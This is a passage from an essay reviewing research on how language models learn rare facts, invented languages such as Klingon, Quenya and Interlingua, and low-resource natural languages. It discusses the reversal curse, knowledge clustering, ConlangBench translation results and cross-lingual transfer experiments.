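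accuracy ≈ *p* + *C* × (1 − Σ μ(*k*) × (1 − *a*ₖ)ᵗ)

Here *p* is the share of pairs that the original texts relate directly, and *C* is the further share that chains can reach. Pairs fill in at different speeds, and μ(*k*) is the proportion that fill in at speed *a*ₖ. Each term (1 − *a*ₖ)ᵗ shrinks toward zero as *t* grows, so accuracy rises more and more slowly and levels off at *p* + *C*. A curve of this shape closely fitted the measured accuracy.

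This ceiling matters for small languages because rewriting a grammar could spell out how its suffixes combine, but no amount of rewriting would add a noun missing from the original. The model also assumes that a language model stores only the links stated in its training text and never infers from Vera's mill that she is in Harrow. This assumption is pessimistic if you think of a language model's knowledge as a web, but there is good evidence for something like it.

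### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the largest version of GPT-3 could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it could supply the description from the name 50.0% of the time, but the name from the description 0.0% of the time, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Training on 30 wordings therefore linked the name and description in only one direction. Models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

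GPT-4 had a similar weakness on real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it the parents from those pairs and asked for their famous children, it succeeded 33% of the time. A study by He and colleagues found a similar order effect with married couples.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, found that later models still had this problem after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to the distribution of text, since most things are mentioned rarely and so seldom appear in both orders. Their remedy was to train on every passage backwards as well as forwards, keeping names intact.

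Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, asked whether such remedies really join the two directions. Ordinary training of Google's Gemma 3 4B still gave almost no correct reversals. Hiding parts of each sentence and making the model fill them in raised accuracy to 45% on invented celebrities. But when the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, accuracy was 0%. Inside the model, a fact and its reverse looked no more closely related than two unrelated facts, as if the model had stored them as separate entries. (The probe could detect only linear relations, so a more complicated link is possible.)

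This counts against the strongest version of the connectivity view, which says that a model that has learned a fact can recall it starting from anything the fact involves. It is less of a problem for the version that requires the links to be in the training text. The frequency view can also explain it, as with the married couples, by counting each direction separately.

A word list for a small language may well have the same effect. If the local word always comes first and the English word second, a model that learns from the list should be better at translating into English than out of it. Berglund and colleagues cite separate research that found this order effect in translation.

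### Does knowledge come in clusters?

The experiments so far concern links to a single fact. In *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models*, Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025) looked at whole neighbourhoods of a knowledge graph, asking whether a model that knows a lot about one thing also knows a lot about the things next to it. "Homophily" is the tendency of connected things in a network to be alike.

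They turned each fact in a graph into a statement and asked a model to reply "True" or "False". The score of an entity *v* (a person, place or thing) is the share of its facts that the model accepts:

*K*(*v*) = facts about *v* that the model calls true ÷ all facts about *v* in the graph

The homophily of *v* is one minus the average difference between its score and the scores of its neighbours:

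*H*(*v*) = 1 − average of |*K*(*v*) − *K*(*u*)| over all neighbours *u*

For example, if a footballer has a score of 0.5 and their neighbours are a club (0.4), a teammate (0.6) and a country (0.9), the differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The average difference is 0.2, so the footballer's homophily is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Sahu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 on five graphs. Three came from Wikipedia and Wikidata, one covered biomedicine and one covered American politics. Homophily typically peaked around 0.8. In part of one Wikipedia graph, scores were uniformly high for a group of countries and uniformly lower for a group of historical football events and players.

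A homophily of 0.8 is not far above chance if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two entities picked at random would then differ by a third on average, which gives a homophily of 0.67. Sahu and colleagues note that most of their averages exceed the 0.74 of Citeseer, a standard example of a network with high homophily. But Citeseer's figure measures whether connected papers belong to the same category, which happens by chance much less often than two scores being close.

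Their comparison with random entities is more useful. They replaced each entity's neighbours with the same number of entities drawn at random from the whole graph, then recalculated homophily. In every graph, entities were more like their true neighbours than like the random ones, and the difference was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that clustering is an intrinsic property of how models organise knowledge.

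### Other reasons for neighbours to score alike

Frequency could produce the same pattern. Countries appear often in training text and are linked to other countries, while old football matches are linked to players whom few documents mention. Sahu and colleagues call their random comparison "degree-matched", but it matches only the number of entities drawn, not how often those entities appear in text or even how many links they have. An earlier version of the study, *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge* (2025), reports that scores rise with an entity's number of links, and suggests that this is because well-linked entities appear more often in training text. A better control would compare each neighbour with an unlinked entity that is equally common in the text.

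It would not be easy to build, because researchers use the same numbers to measure popularity and connectedness. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), for instance, measures an entity's popularity by the number of links pointing to it.

The way the score is calculated also makes neighbours' scores more similar. A fact connecting two neighbours counts toward both their scores, whereas two random entities rarely share a fact. Suppose every entity has two facts and the model's reply to each is as random as a coin toss, so there is no clustering. Neighbours then have an average homophily of 0.75, and unrelated entities about 0.63. The effect is weaker for entities with many facts, but it accounts for some of the gap between true and random neighbours.

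The other difficulty is that every statement in the test was true, so a model that always answered "True" would get a perfect score on every entity. A constant tendency to agree would not by itself make scores more similar between neighbouring entities than between unconnected ones, but a tendency that varied by subject would. For example, a model might agree with any plausible statement about a country and doubt any statement about an obscure match.

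Sahu and colleagues' own fine-tuning results suggest that this is a real concern. They trained Llama 3 8B on 4,000 statements from one of the Wikipedia graphs, then tested it on others about entirely different entities. The share of test statements it called true rose from 63.3% to 89.1%. The training could hardly have taught it those facts, so it probably became readier to answer "True".

Information about neighbours also adds little to predictions of a score. In the earlier version, a program without this information estimated the scores of new entities with an average error of 16 to 28 points, depending on the graph. Adding it reduced the error by two to four points. The result may reflect real clustering, but this study can't separate clustering from frequency and agreement.

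### What the two views predict for a small language

On both views, a model should do well on subjects that many varied documents cover, so those subjects can't show which view is right. Grammar that follows from a rule can't either, because Kalai and Vempala's argument about rare facts doesn't apply to anything a model can work out. The views can be tested on arbitrary facts that appear often but have few links to other facts, or that appear rarely but have many.

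| Subject | Text about it | If frequency matters most | If connectivity matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language's family and word order, in one standard encyclopedia entry | Little | Weak | Strong, because entries on other languages have the same form |
| The local name of a common crop, similar to its name in a major language | Little | Weak | Strong |
| The content of a prayer that thousands of pages repeat word for word | Much | Strong | Weak on questions, even if the model can recite it |

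The first row is the celebrity result applied to languages. The second depends on overlap in vocabulary, which is easier to test with invented languages. Such links would matter most where varied text is scarce. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) used 200 to 300 short documents about each invented entity in each language to imitate how facts appear in real text. Most small languages have far fewer documents about a local subject.

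GPT-4o's poor results on Arčon and colleagues' questions are some evidence against the prediction in the first row, because the questions are based on an atlas that describes languages in a uniform format. But the atlas is a database, and GPT-4o may have seen few of its entries written out as sentences.

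## Invented languages as a test: Klingon, Quenya and Interlingua

Invented languages are useful for testing whether resemblance to a major language helps a model with rare words, because their designers decided where the words would come from. J. R. R. Tolkien made up the vocabulary of Quenya, the high Elvish of *The Lord of the Rings*, and Okrand made up the vocabulary of Klingon. Interlingua, which dates from 1951, takes most of its words from the Romance languages and English. Linguists call a made-up vocabulary a priori and a borrowed one a posteriori.

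"Free and equal in dignity" is *libere e equal in dignitate* in Interlingua. In Kotava, a language meant for international use whose vocabulary is not based on existing languages, it is *nuyaf is miltaf gu bagaliuca*. Invented languages other than Esperanto have so little text that a few researchers can collect much of it and estimate how much was in a model's training data.

### Translating 21 languages

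For ConlangBench, which appeared in August 2026, Jeong and colleagues chose 21 languages that have an international language code and are listed as artificial in Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages. Five are a priori (Klingon, Quenya, Kotava, Láadan and Tolkien's other main Elvish language, Sindarin), and the other 16 are a posteriori. Twelve models translated sentences between English and each language, in both directions. Ten were open models with roughly 2 to 32 billion parameters, and the other two were the proprietary GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

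The researchers scored the translations with chrF++, which counts matching short sequences of characters and words. If *P* is the share of the model's sequences that appear in the reference translation, and *R* is the share of the reference's sequences that appear in the model's version, then

score = 100 × 5*PR* ÷ (4*P* + *R*)

Missing material lowers the score more than surplus material does. When precision (*P*) is 0.5 and recall (*R*) is 0.25, the score is 28, but swapping the two values raises it to 42. The score gives some credit for a nearly correct word but little for a good translation that uses different words.

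Because borrowed words often look like English ones, a model could score points on an a posteriori language by copying the English sentence. Jeong and colleagues therefore also calculated how far each score exceeded the score for copying.

| Models and direction | A posteriori | A priori |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, into the language | 21.3 | 9.2 |
| Open models, into English | 35.2 | 14.5 |
| Open models, into the language, minus copying | 5.9 | −1.8 |
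| Open models, into English, minus copying | 20.1 | 4.5 |
| Proprietary models, into the language, minus copying | 22.6 | 15.6 |
| Proprietary models, into English, minus copying | 33.8 | 31.1 |

Resemblance to English explains about a third of the open models' gap when they translate into the invented languages, and a quarter when they translate into English. The rest is a real advantage for languages with borrowed vocabulary. The open models did worse on average when writing in the a priori languages than if they had repeated the English.

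The two proprietary models were almost as good at understanding a priori languages as a posteriori ones. Nobody outside the companies knows how much Klingon or Quenya was in their training data, so the cause could be more text, greater size or both. The averages are also rough, because Láadan counts as much as Klingon even though it has only 223 sentence pairs, about 22 of them in the test set.

### "A woman is reading"

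The Klingon for this sentence, *laDtaH be'*, consists of the verb *laD* ("read") with the suffix *-taH* for an action in progress, followed by *be'* ("woman"). OLMo 2 7B answered *nuqneH*, a well-known Klingon greeting, and OLMo 2 13B gave the same greeting plus another word. Qwen3.5 27B repeated *qap'* five times. Gemma 4 31B wrote *be'nI' ghoS*, which contains the letters *be'* but no form of *laD*. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference exactly.

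The frequency view would predict an error like the greeting. Pages about Star Trek often quote *nuqneH*, so even a small model has probably stored it, whereas the verb for "read" seldom comes up. The two correct answers also support that view, since a model could not have worked out *laDtaH* from a resemblance to English or Latin.

The models made a different kind of error in Interlingua. "This country is small" is *Iste pais es parve*, and four of the twelve models got it exactly right. Most of the others produced something that a speaker of a Romance language could follow, such as *Esta landa es petite*. One small model wrote Latin, *Haec patria est parva*. The models had evidently relied on related languages, which made their answers understandable but did not show which words Interlingua's designers had chosen. Most models were better at translating out of these languages than into them,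 probably because the meaning of a word like *parve* can be guessed, while using it instead of *petite* requires having learned the vocabulary.

Some a posteriori languages benefited little from their borrowings. The name Volapük combines the English words "world" and "speak", but both are so altered that few readers would recognise them. Models scored much lower on Volapük than on similar languages such as Interlingua. Lojban also disguises its borrowed words, and the open models handled it badly. A word's origin appears to help only if it is still visible in the spelling.

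The proprietary models did better at writing Toki Pona (averaging 52.1) than at translating it into English (34.5), the reverse of the usual pattern. Toki Pona has only about 130 words, which speakers combine to express everything else, so working out what a combination means is harder than remembering the words.

### How much of each language had the model seen?

Jeong and colleagues estimated exposure to each language by counting how often up to 10,000 eight-token sequences from it appeared in the training text of OLMo 2 13B, then averaging the counts. They chose this model because it was the newest open one whose training text they could search. Among a posteriori languages, those with higher average counts tended to have higher translation scores, with correlations of 0.73 in one direction of translation and 0.56 in the other. Among a priori languages, scores were about the same however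 often the sequences appeared.

This is only weak evidence against the frequency view, under which more Klingon text should mean better Klingon. With only five a priori languages, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. OLMo 2 13B was also so poor at all five that its scores varied little. Kandpal and colleagues had the same difficulty with very rare facts. The counts for a posteriori languages may be slightly inflated, since a short stretch of Interlingua can also occur in Latin or Italian text.

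A second experiment tested whether missing vocabulary was the problem. For every word in a sentence, the researchers searched the language's dictionary for the entry with the most similar spelling and added it to the prompt. When translating into English, Qwen3.5 9B gained an average of 9.8 points on a priori languages and 5.1 on a posteriori ones, while OLMo 2 13B gained 8.2 and 6.2. The search could pick the wrong entry, because a suffix can make a word look more like an unrelated entry than its own. Even so, the larger gains on a priori languages suggest that the models lacked the words of those languages and could partly guess the words of a posteriori ones.

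### What more text does

Jeong and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5 9B further on each of the eight languages that had more than 20,000 sentence pairs, testing it each time the amount of training text doubled. The table gives scores for translation from English.

| Training tokens | Quenya | Klingon | Lojban | Interlingua |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 58.3 |
| 16,384 | 11.3 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 60.3 |
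| 65,536 | 28.3 | 14.3 | 14.0 | 64.6 |
| 262,144 | 50.7 | 34.9 | 26.6 | 68.1 |
| 1,048,576 | 68.3 | 56.5 | 43.5 | 70.8 |

Scores in Quenya and Klingon barely improved over roughly the first 16,000 tokens, then rose steeply. The rise looks steep partly because the researchers plotted tokens on a logarithmic scale. Quenya gained 7.7 points from the second 16,384 tokens and 7.5 from the last 524,288, so after the slow start each additional token helped less. The slow start would also appear on a linear scale, since the first 16,384 tokens added only 2.7 points. After that, each doubling of the text added about 9.5 points to Quenya and 8 to Klingon. Kandpal and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which each tenfold increase in documents raised accuracy by a similar amount.

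The two a priori languages also had more room to improve, so the researchers divided each gain by the largest gain possible. On that measure, Quenya closed about 65% of the gap to a perfect score and Interlingua 30%, so the difference remains. To check whether the slow start was related to being made for fiction, they also trained the model on Kotava, and its curve followed those of Quenya and Klingon. The labels are an imperfect guide to these results, because Lojban counts as a posteriori but started as low as Klingon and took just as long to begin improving.

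By the end, Quenya had nearly caught up with Interlingua. Familiar vocabulary therefore seems to give a language an early advantage, but enough text can largely make up for the lack of it. The training was unusually favourable, however, because the data contained only sentence pairs in the format of the test, with none of the unrelated text that reduced how much models stored in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

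Jeong and colleagues also looked for changes inside the model. They took 100 words from each language with their English meanings and compared the model's internal representations of them:

alignment = average similarity of a word to its own meaning − average similarity of a word to the other words' meanings

Alignment rose during training, so the sentence pairs were connecting the new words to English words the model already knew. Because repetition was creating these links, the two accounts are harder to separate.

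In Toki Pona, the model had to learn to express meanings by combining words, as well as recall the words themselves. For "My hovercraft is full of eels", the untrained model wrote a sentence meaning roughly "I fix eels", with *eels* left in English. After 65,536 tokens of training, it wrote one meaning "My house has many eels", still using the English word *eel*. After 262,144 tokens, it wrote *tomo tawa telo mi li jo e kala linja*, literally "My water-moving house has a rope fish", which is close to how a speaker would put it. Toki Pona has no word for "hovercraft" or "eel", so the model did not need to learn one for either.

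### Is shared vocabulary only frequency by another name?

Shared vocabulary is a form of connectivity. A model that already associates the Latin *dignitate* with "dignity" needs less Interlingua text to learn the Interlingua word. The frequency view could also explain this, because a shared word appears more often in the training data. Spanish and Interlingua both use *es* for "is", so if Spanish text counts, the Interlingua verb appears there many millions of times.

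The reply is partly convincing, but Spanish text doesn't state that Interlingua uses *es*. To benefit from Spanish, the model has to treat a word in one language as evidence about a word in another, which is a link between facts. If every Spanish document counts toward Interlingua, the frequency view now includes its rival's main claim. If only Interlingua documents count, the frequency view cannot easily explain why Interlingua started 50 points ahead of Klingon in Qwen3.5 9B, unless that model had seen far more Interlingua. It may have, but Jeong and colleagues could not search its training text to check.

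The evidence so far favours connectivity as the explanation for languages with very little text, and frequency as the explanation for how a model becomes fluent from there. A cleaner test would compare borrowed and invented words within one language, so that grammar, subject matter and the amount of text stayed the same. Camlang, a language that linguistics students at Cambridge and Oxford invented for research, would suit this test. Its dictionary has 698 made-up roots and 42 recognisable borrowings, such as *rajdiw* for "radio", but the published results do not compare the two groups.

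### Having the rules and using them

Camlang, by contrast, was designed to test whether a model can use a language when given a full description of it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room*, gave models a grammar book and a 1,511-entry dictionary, then asked 47 everyday multiple-choice questions in Camlang. They kept both books private, so the language could not have been in the models' training data. Tests with Kalamang can't rule out earlier exposure, because that language's grammar book is online.

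GPT-5 answered 47% of the questions correctly, compared with 96% when the same questions were in English. Random guessing would give 17%. A first-year linguistics student with the same two books scored 87%, taking about eleven minutes per question.

Looking up Camlang words requires knowing the grammar. The dictionary lists *ghöt* ("needs") under *xöt*, because the word's first consonant changes in a sentence. One question was what a child who wants to survive needs to do. GPT-4o used a search tool on the files to look for *ghöt* and most of the question's other words, and found nothing. It chose the correct answer, "he needs to eat", and gave as its reason that the option seemed simple and direct.

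Liu and colleagues read the models' explanations to find out how many correct answers were of this sort. Of GPT-5's 22 correct answers, 10 came with a complete and correct analysis of the question's grammar. Fourteen passed a lenient standard, which allowed omissions but not mistakes about meaning. None passed the strictest standard, which required a full account of the question and every answer option. The student passed it on 55% of all questions. The strictest standard probably underrates GPT-5, which usually interpreted the options correctly but didn't write out every step.

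The Camlang test is small, had one human participant and used models from 2025. In 2026, the jury of the International Linguistics Olympiad graded AI solutions to new puzzles that require working out a language's rules from examples. Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues report in *The IOL-AI Challenge* that one model's score was equivalent to a gold medal. The Camlang results are therefore less useful for judging how well current models describe or use a language than as evidence that these are separate abilities.

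Linguists also distinguish between using a language and describing it. Arčon and colleagues note that having a language's structure is not the same as talking about it, and the linguist Gašper Beguš, interviewed by Quanta Magazine (2025), uses "metalinguistic" for the ability to think about a language as well as use it. A model that correctly explains Klingon word order could therefore fail to write a Klingon sentence even if it knew the words, because it may not apply the rule it explained.

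Unusual rules seem to be harder for models to apply. Taguchi and Sproat asked models to rearrange 45 English sentences to fit nine sets of grammatical rules, eight loosely based on real languages and one deliberately strange. The models did better with patterns that are common among the world's languages, even though the instructions stated what to do and putting the object first is in principle no harder than putting the verb last. Klingon's object-verb-subject order is rare, so frequency may affect accuracy even on the part of a language that follows from a rule.

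### Two descriptions of Quenya from memory

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had models write an encyclopedia without looking anything up. Each model began with an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush, then kept writing articles on the subjects its earlier articles linked to. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini both reached Quenya through Tolkien.

Llama's *Quenya* article in LLMpedia has the main points right. Tolkien created the language, it relies heavily on suffixes, it has grammatical cases, and people compare it to Finnish. Several of its details are wrong or doubtful:

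- It repeatedly gives Welsh as an influence. According to Langmaker, a website about invented languages, Finnish inspired Quenya, with some influence from Latin and Greek, and Welsh inspired Sindarin. Llama seems to have given one Elvish language the history of the other.
- It includes Ludwig Wittgenstein among philosophers who explored what Quenya implies for the philosophy of language. Wittgenstein died in 1951. Most readers first met Quenya in Frodo's greeting to the Elves, which appeared in print in 1954, as Carl Hostetter notes in *Tolkien's Invented Languages*. The claim is almost certainly false, and so is a similar one about the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, who died in 1942.
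- It has Noam Chomsky studying Quenya's implications for grammar, and the computer scientists Donald Knuth and Tim Berners-Lee exploring its use in language processing. Dates do not rule these claims out, and the article offers no support for them, so they are best called unsupported.

Each of the doubtful sentences describes two famous people from some field exploring what Quenya means for that field. Llama may have filled in this pattern with the most common names.

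GPT-5-mini's article on the same subject is more reliable. It dates Quenya from the 1910s to the 1970s, which fits Hostetter's account, and correctly credits two of the scripts to the characters who invented them in Tolkien's stories. It also attributes "vowel harmony-like distributions" to Quenya. The model may have carried this over from Finnish, a better-known language that has vowel harmony (a rule about which vowels can occur together in a word), but the phrase is too vague to prove wrong.

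Both articles have a section on vocabulary, but neither section gives an ordinary Quenya word with its meaning. They discuss where the words came from and what they resemble. The articles therefore don't show a model making up words, but they do show that a model can write about a language's vocabulary without giving ordinary words and their meanings, which a translation request would require. The omission also doesn't prove that the models lacked the words. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a companion paper by Saeed and Razniewski, points out that each article is a single attempt, so it samples what a model brings up and not everything it knows.

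Their check of a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles is consistent with this. Another model compared individual claims with Wikipedia and judged 68.4% supported, 1.2% contradicted and 30.5% neither. Claims like the one about Chomsky would mostly fall into the last group, because no reference work explicitly denies them.

### Elvish that Tolkien never wrote

All of this assumes there is a correct answer to compare with. Klingon has one because Okrand published a dictionary, but much of Quenya doesn't because Tolkien never finished the language. "I'll never finish making it," he told an interviewer, as quoted in MultiLingual's *J.R.R. Tolkien's Life in Languages*.

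Tolkien also kept revising Quenya. Hostetter, who edits Tolkien's linguistic papers, writes that even the pronouns and verb tenses were open to sweeping revision throughout Tolkien's life. According to the Real Elvish Academy, the words for "before" and "after" changed so often that they are hard to fit into one consistent scheme. In *The Tolkienian Linguistics FAQ* (2006), Hostetter concludes that nobody can speak Quenya and that its supposed mature form is a selection of material from different decades, which enthusiasts have smoothed into a single language.

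Real Elvish's *About Neo-Elvish* explains how enthusiasts who want to write in Elvish fill the gaps Tolkien left. He left a Quenya verb *niquita-*, "to whiten", but none for "to blush". Fans took his ancient root for "red", added the ending that means "to make", and applied his Quenya sound changes to get *carnita-*, which they mark with an asterisk to show that it isn't his. People other than Tolkien also wrote the Elvish in the *Lord of the Rings* films.

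People disagree about the value of such words. Hostetter regards new compositions as a kind of fan fiction, enjoyable but not authentic. Real Elvish counters in effect that the community rejects anything that does not follow Tolkien's methods. Tolkien Gateway's *Neo Elvish* takes a middle position, describing the new forms as reconstructions from his writings, some more arbitrary than others.

A model learns from both Tolkien's own Elvish and later reconstructions. Reconstructed Elvish is more regular, and much of it is online, so both accounts of accuracy predict that a model will learn it more readily than Tolkien's shifting drafts. The model can then give the same answer every time to a question that Tolkien answered in several ways or not at all. Even an a priori vocabulary is partly predictable. Someone who knows the roots and sound changes can derive *carnita-*, although they still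 have to remember the root for "red".

The same problem affects ConlangBench. Tolkien left only short texts in Quenya, so other people must have written most of the benchmark's nearly 30,000 Quenya sentence pairs. The listed sources include translations from the video game Minecraft, Real Elvish, and Ardalambion, a site whose Quenya Hostetter singles out as artificial and homogenised. The rise from 8.6 to 68.3 shows that a model can learn the Quenya in this collection, but not how closely its Quenya would match Tolkien's. Regular grammar and repeated game phrases may have made the collection easier to learn.

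Jeong and colleagues did not measure confidence, so the models that answered *nuqneH* may or may not have given it a high probability. Saeed and Razniewski tried a prompt that asked for a confidence figure beside each linked name, but used a version without it for the large runs. Anyone judging a model's confidence in Quenya would first have to choose which source counts as correct. Suppose a model gives *carnita-* for "to blush" in ten attempts out of ten. Its complete confidence is justified if the standard is Real Elvish's word list, but not if it is Tolkien's papers, because he never wrote the word.

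## Low-resource natural languages: why accuracy differs by subject within one language

Most questions about an invented language concern the language itself, but speakers of Greek or Zulu also use their language to ask about medicine, foreign countries and local singers. A model may have learned the answer in that language, in another one, or not at all. Its accuracy can therefore differ greatly between subjects, even though its command of the language is the same.

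### Twelve languages in one training set

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested one model on the same 1,197 facts in twelve languages. The researchers chose OLMo-7B because its training text, Dolma, and versions of the model saved during training are public. The facts covered twelve relations, including capitals, continents, religions and places of birth. Each prompt gave three worked examples and then a short question, such as where France's capital is located. An answer counted as right if it contained the expected name. The researchers repeated the test on more than a hundred saved versions, the last of which had processed about 1.7 trillion tokens.

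Dolma is mostly English and contains much less text in the other eleven languages. Those languages are far from the world's smallest, and Arčon and colleagues put Spanish in their top class for digital resources. The results show how a model handles languages that are scarce in its training data. A model would probably do worse in a language in which little text exists anywhere.

In English, accuracy reached about 80% after an eighth of the training and barely rose after that. In Arabic, Japanese and Korean, it levelled off much lower, before step 2,000 of 400,000.

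Liu and colleagues estimated fact frequency by counting the Dolma documents that contain both names in the language of the question. Across all twelve languages, the logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled the fact. The correlation is probably this high partly because each probability was calculated from a group of facts. Each answer is either right or wrong, so a probability has to come from several facts, presumably ones with similar counts. Liu and colleagues do not say whether or how they grouped them.

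Grouping averages away the differences between individual facts. Suppose facts are split into five equal groups, from rare to frequent, and the model recalls 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the facts in them. The correlation is 1 across the five groups but only about 0.31 across individual facts. The 0.93 correlation is good evidence that the model recalls frequent facts more often on average, but much weaker evidence of whether it will recall a particular fact.

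A second test addresses this more directly. For each language, the researchers found the document count that best separated recalled facts from missed ones, then predicted a right answer at or above that threshold and a wrong one below it. The table excludes facts whose names are spelled identically in another of the twelve languages, because a search for "France" and "Paris" matches both French and English documents. The fourth column, calculated from the researchers' counts, gives the accuracy of making the same prediction for every fact.

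| Language | Threshold (documents) | Rule is right | Same prediction every time | Recalled facts that fall below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82.2% | 81.7% | 7 of 747 |
| French | 19 | 62.4% | 60.4% | 134 of 570 |
| Spanish | 5 | 58.5% | 53.3% | 106 of 497 |
| Catalan | 2,506 | 60.4% | 59.6% | 359 of 384 |
| Turkish | 3,068 | 63.6% | 62.5% | 369 of 396 |
| Russian | 201 | 70.2% | 69.0% | 319 of 336 |
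| Chinese | 502 | 74.6% | 73.7% | 296 of 313 |
| Ukrainian | 219 | 77.8% | 77.7% | 238 of 241 |
| Korean | 402 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 238 of 239 |
| Japanese | 352 | 81.8% | 81.6% | 212 of 220 |
| Greek | 483 | 83.5% | 83.4% | 190 of 194 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 82.5% | 82.5% | 209 of 210 |

The rule is about five points better than always predicting the same outcome in Spanish, two in French, and hardly more than one in any other language. Liu and colleagues call it a strong predictor for many languages because it does much better than random guessing. It does well in Arabic because the model gets most Arabic questions wrong and the rule predicts failure for every fact but one. The thresholds therefore aren't the number of documents a model needs to learn a fact in Arabic or Greek.

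Frequency still matters in these languages. In Russian, the model recalled 17 of the 21 facts above the frequency threshold (81%), compared with 31% of all the Russian facts. But so few facts are frequent in Russian, Greek or Korean that frequency within the language cannot explain most of the model's right answers.

### The rare facts that the model recalled

Liu and colleagues attribute most of the recalled facts below the thresholds to cross-lingual transfer from English, where the same facts are usually common. A fact below the threshold is not always rare, since an Arabic fact that appears in 3,000 documents would count. The recalled facts were concentrated in a few relations, especially those with few possible answers, such as continents and religions. Accuracy was also fairly high in non-Latin-script languages for musical instruments and for manufacturers, whose brand names often keep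 their English spelling. In Arabic, accuracy on places of birth was close to zero.

Guessing could produce part of this pattern. There are only a handful of continents, and the worked examples show the model what sort of answer to give, so it will sometimes name the right continent without having learned the fact in any language. A birthplace is much harder to guess. The concentration in continents and religions is therefore weaker evidence of transfer than it appears.

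Languages in the Latin alphabet benefited across more relations, including citizenship, probably because they share tokens with English. *Bulgària* in Catalan and *Bulgaristan* in Turkish overlap with "Bulgaria", so what the model links to the English name is already partly linked to the Catalan and Turkish names. Script seemed to matter more than ancestry. Turkish, which is unrelated to English, kept improving throughout training, while Greek, a distant relative of English with its own alphabet, levelled off early. But French and Spanish are also better represented in Dolma than most of the others, so script isn't the only difference. Ukrainian may have benefited from Russian, with which it shares an alphabet.

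The best evidence for transfer comes from the model's internal representations. Liu and colleagues compared the representation of each question with that of its English version. For facts below the threshold, the two became more similar when the model answered correctly than when it didn't, and this difference lasted from about training step 50,000 onward.

But the representations of the missed facts also moved closer to English during training, and the model still didn't recall them. To say in Greek which instrument someone plays, a model has to recognise the person from the Greek spelling, find the fact, and produce the Greek word for the instrument. Similar representations help with the first step and perhaps the second, but they don't help the model produce a Greek word it hasn't learned well enough.

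### Deleting people from the Persian text

Liu and colleagues could only observe what was in Dolma, but Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) controlled the training text in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They took a small model (572 million parameters) trained on English and code, and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. In other versions, they first deleted sentences bearing on 500 test facts. The experiment directly tests how accuracy varies by subject within a language, because Persian as a whole is plentiful but particular people and places are missing from it.

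For each fact, the model had to rank the right answer above four wrong ones. The wrong answers were deliberately similar to the right one. For a Persian poet's birthplace, for example, all the options were Iranian cities.

| Persian text used in training | Share of text deleted | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None (English-only model) | – | 26.0% |
| Everything | 0% | 46.6% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
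| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Without random sentences that name neither | 7.8% | 47.2% |

Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment left open whether the loss came from the content that was deleted or from the second model having 30% less text to learn from. In the last row, randomly deleting a similar amount of text did no harm, so the loss came from what the deleted sentences contained.

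More than half of the loss appeared only when the researchers deleted sentences that name the subject without the answer. Oji and colleagues think the answer was often in a neighbouring sentence. If so, the model was still trained on the fact, and a count of documents containing both names would have included it. The sentences without the answer may also have helped by linking the person to a period, a profession or a region. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, but it shows that a count of sentences containing both names misses much of what a model learns from.

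In another version, the researchers replaced the deleted sentences with neutral ones that kept the person's name but gave no relevant facts. Accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. Repeating a name in Persian did not help the model connect it to what it had learned in English, and may have hindered it.

After every mention of the subject was removed from the Persian text, the model was right in Persian on 39.9% of the facts it knew in English and on 24.4% of those it didn't. The English-only model had almost no such gap, so the Persian training had allowed some knowledge to transfer from English, but the model still couldn't use most of its English knowledge in Persian.

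Transfer also depended on how often the subject appeared in English. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions transferred at close to the English-only model's rate, compared with 46–51% for subjects with between 100,000 and 10 million. This makes facts about Persian culture less likely to transfer. The people and places Oji and colleagues classed as Persian-related appeared about as often in the Persian text as the globally famous ones, but had a median of 284 English mentions, compared with 196,000 for the famous ones.

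The transfer rate was 41.5% for the globally famous subjects and 25.0% for the Persian-related ones. This difference could be chance, because the model got so few Persian-related facts right in English that the second figure is based on only about 24. The evidence is stronger that the model lacked knowledge of the Persian-related facts even in English, where it got 21.1% right and random guessing would give 20%.

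When the wrong answers were drawn at random, the order reversed, and the Persian-related facts appeared to transfer better (55.2% against 48.7%). A Persian name is a good clue when only one of the five cities is in Iran. Tests with wrong answers that are easy to rule out can therefore make a model look knowledgeable about a culture when it has learned only which names go with which country.

### Facts recorded in one language

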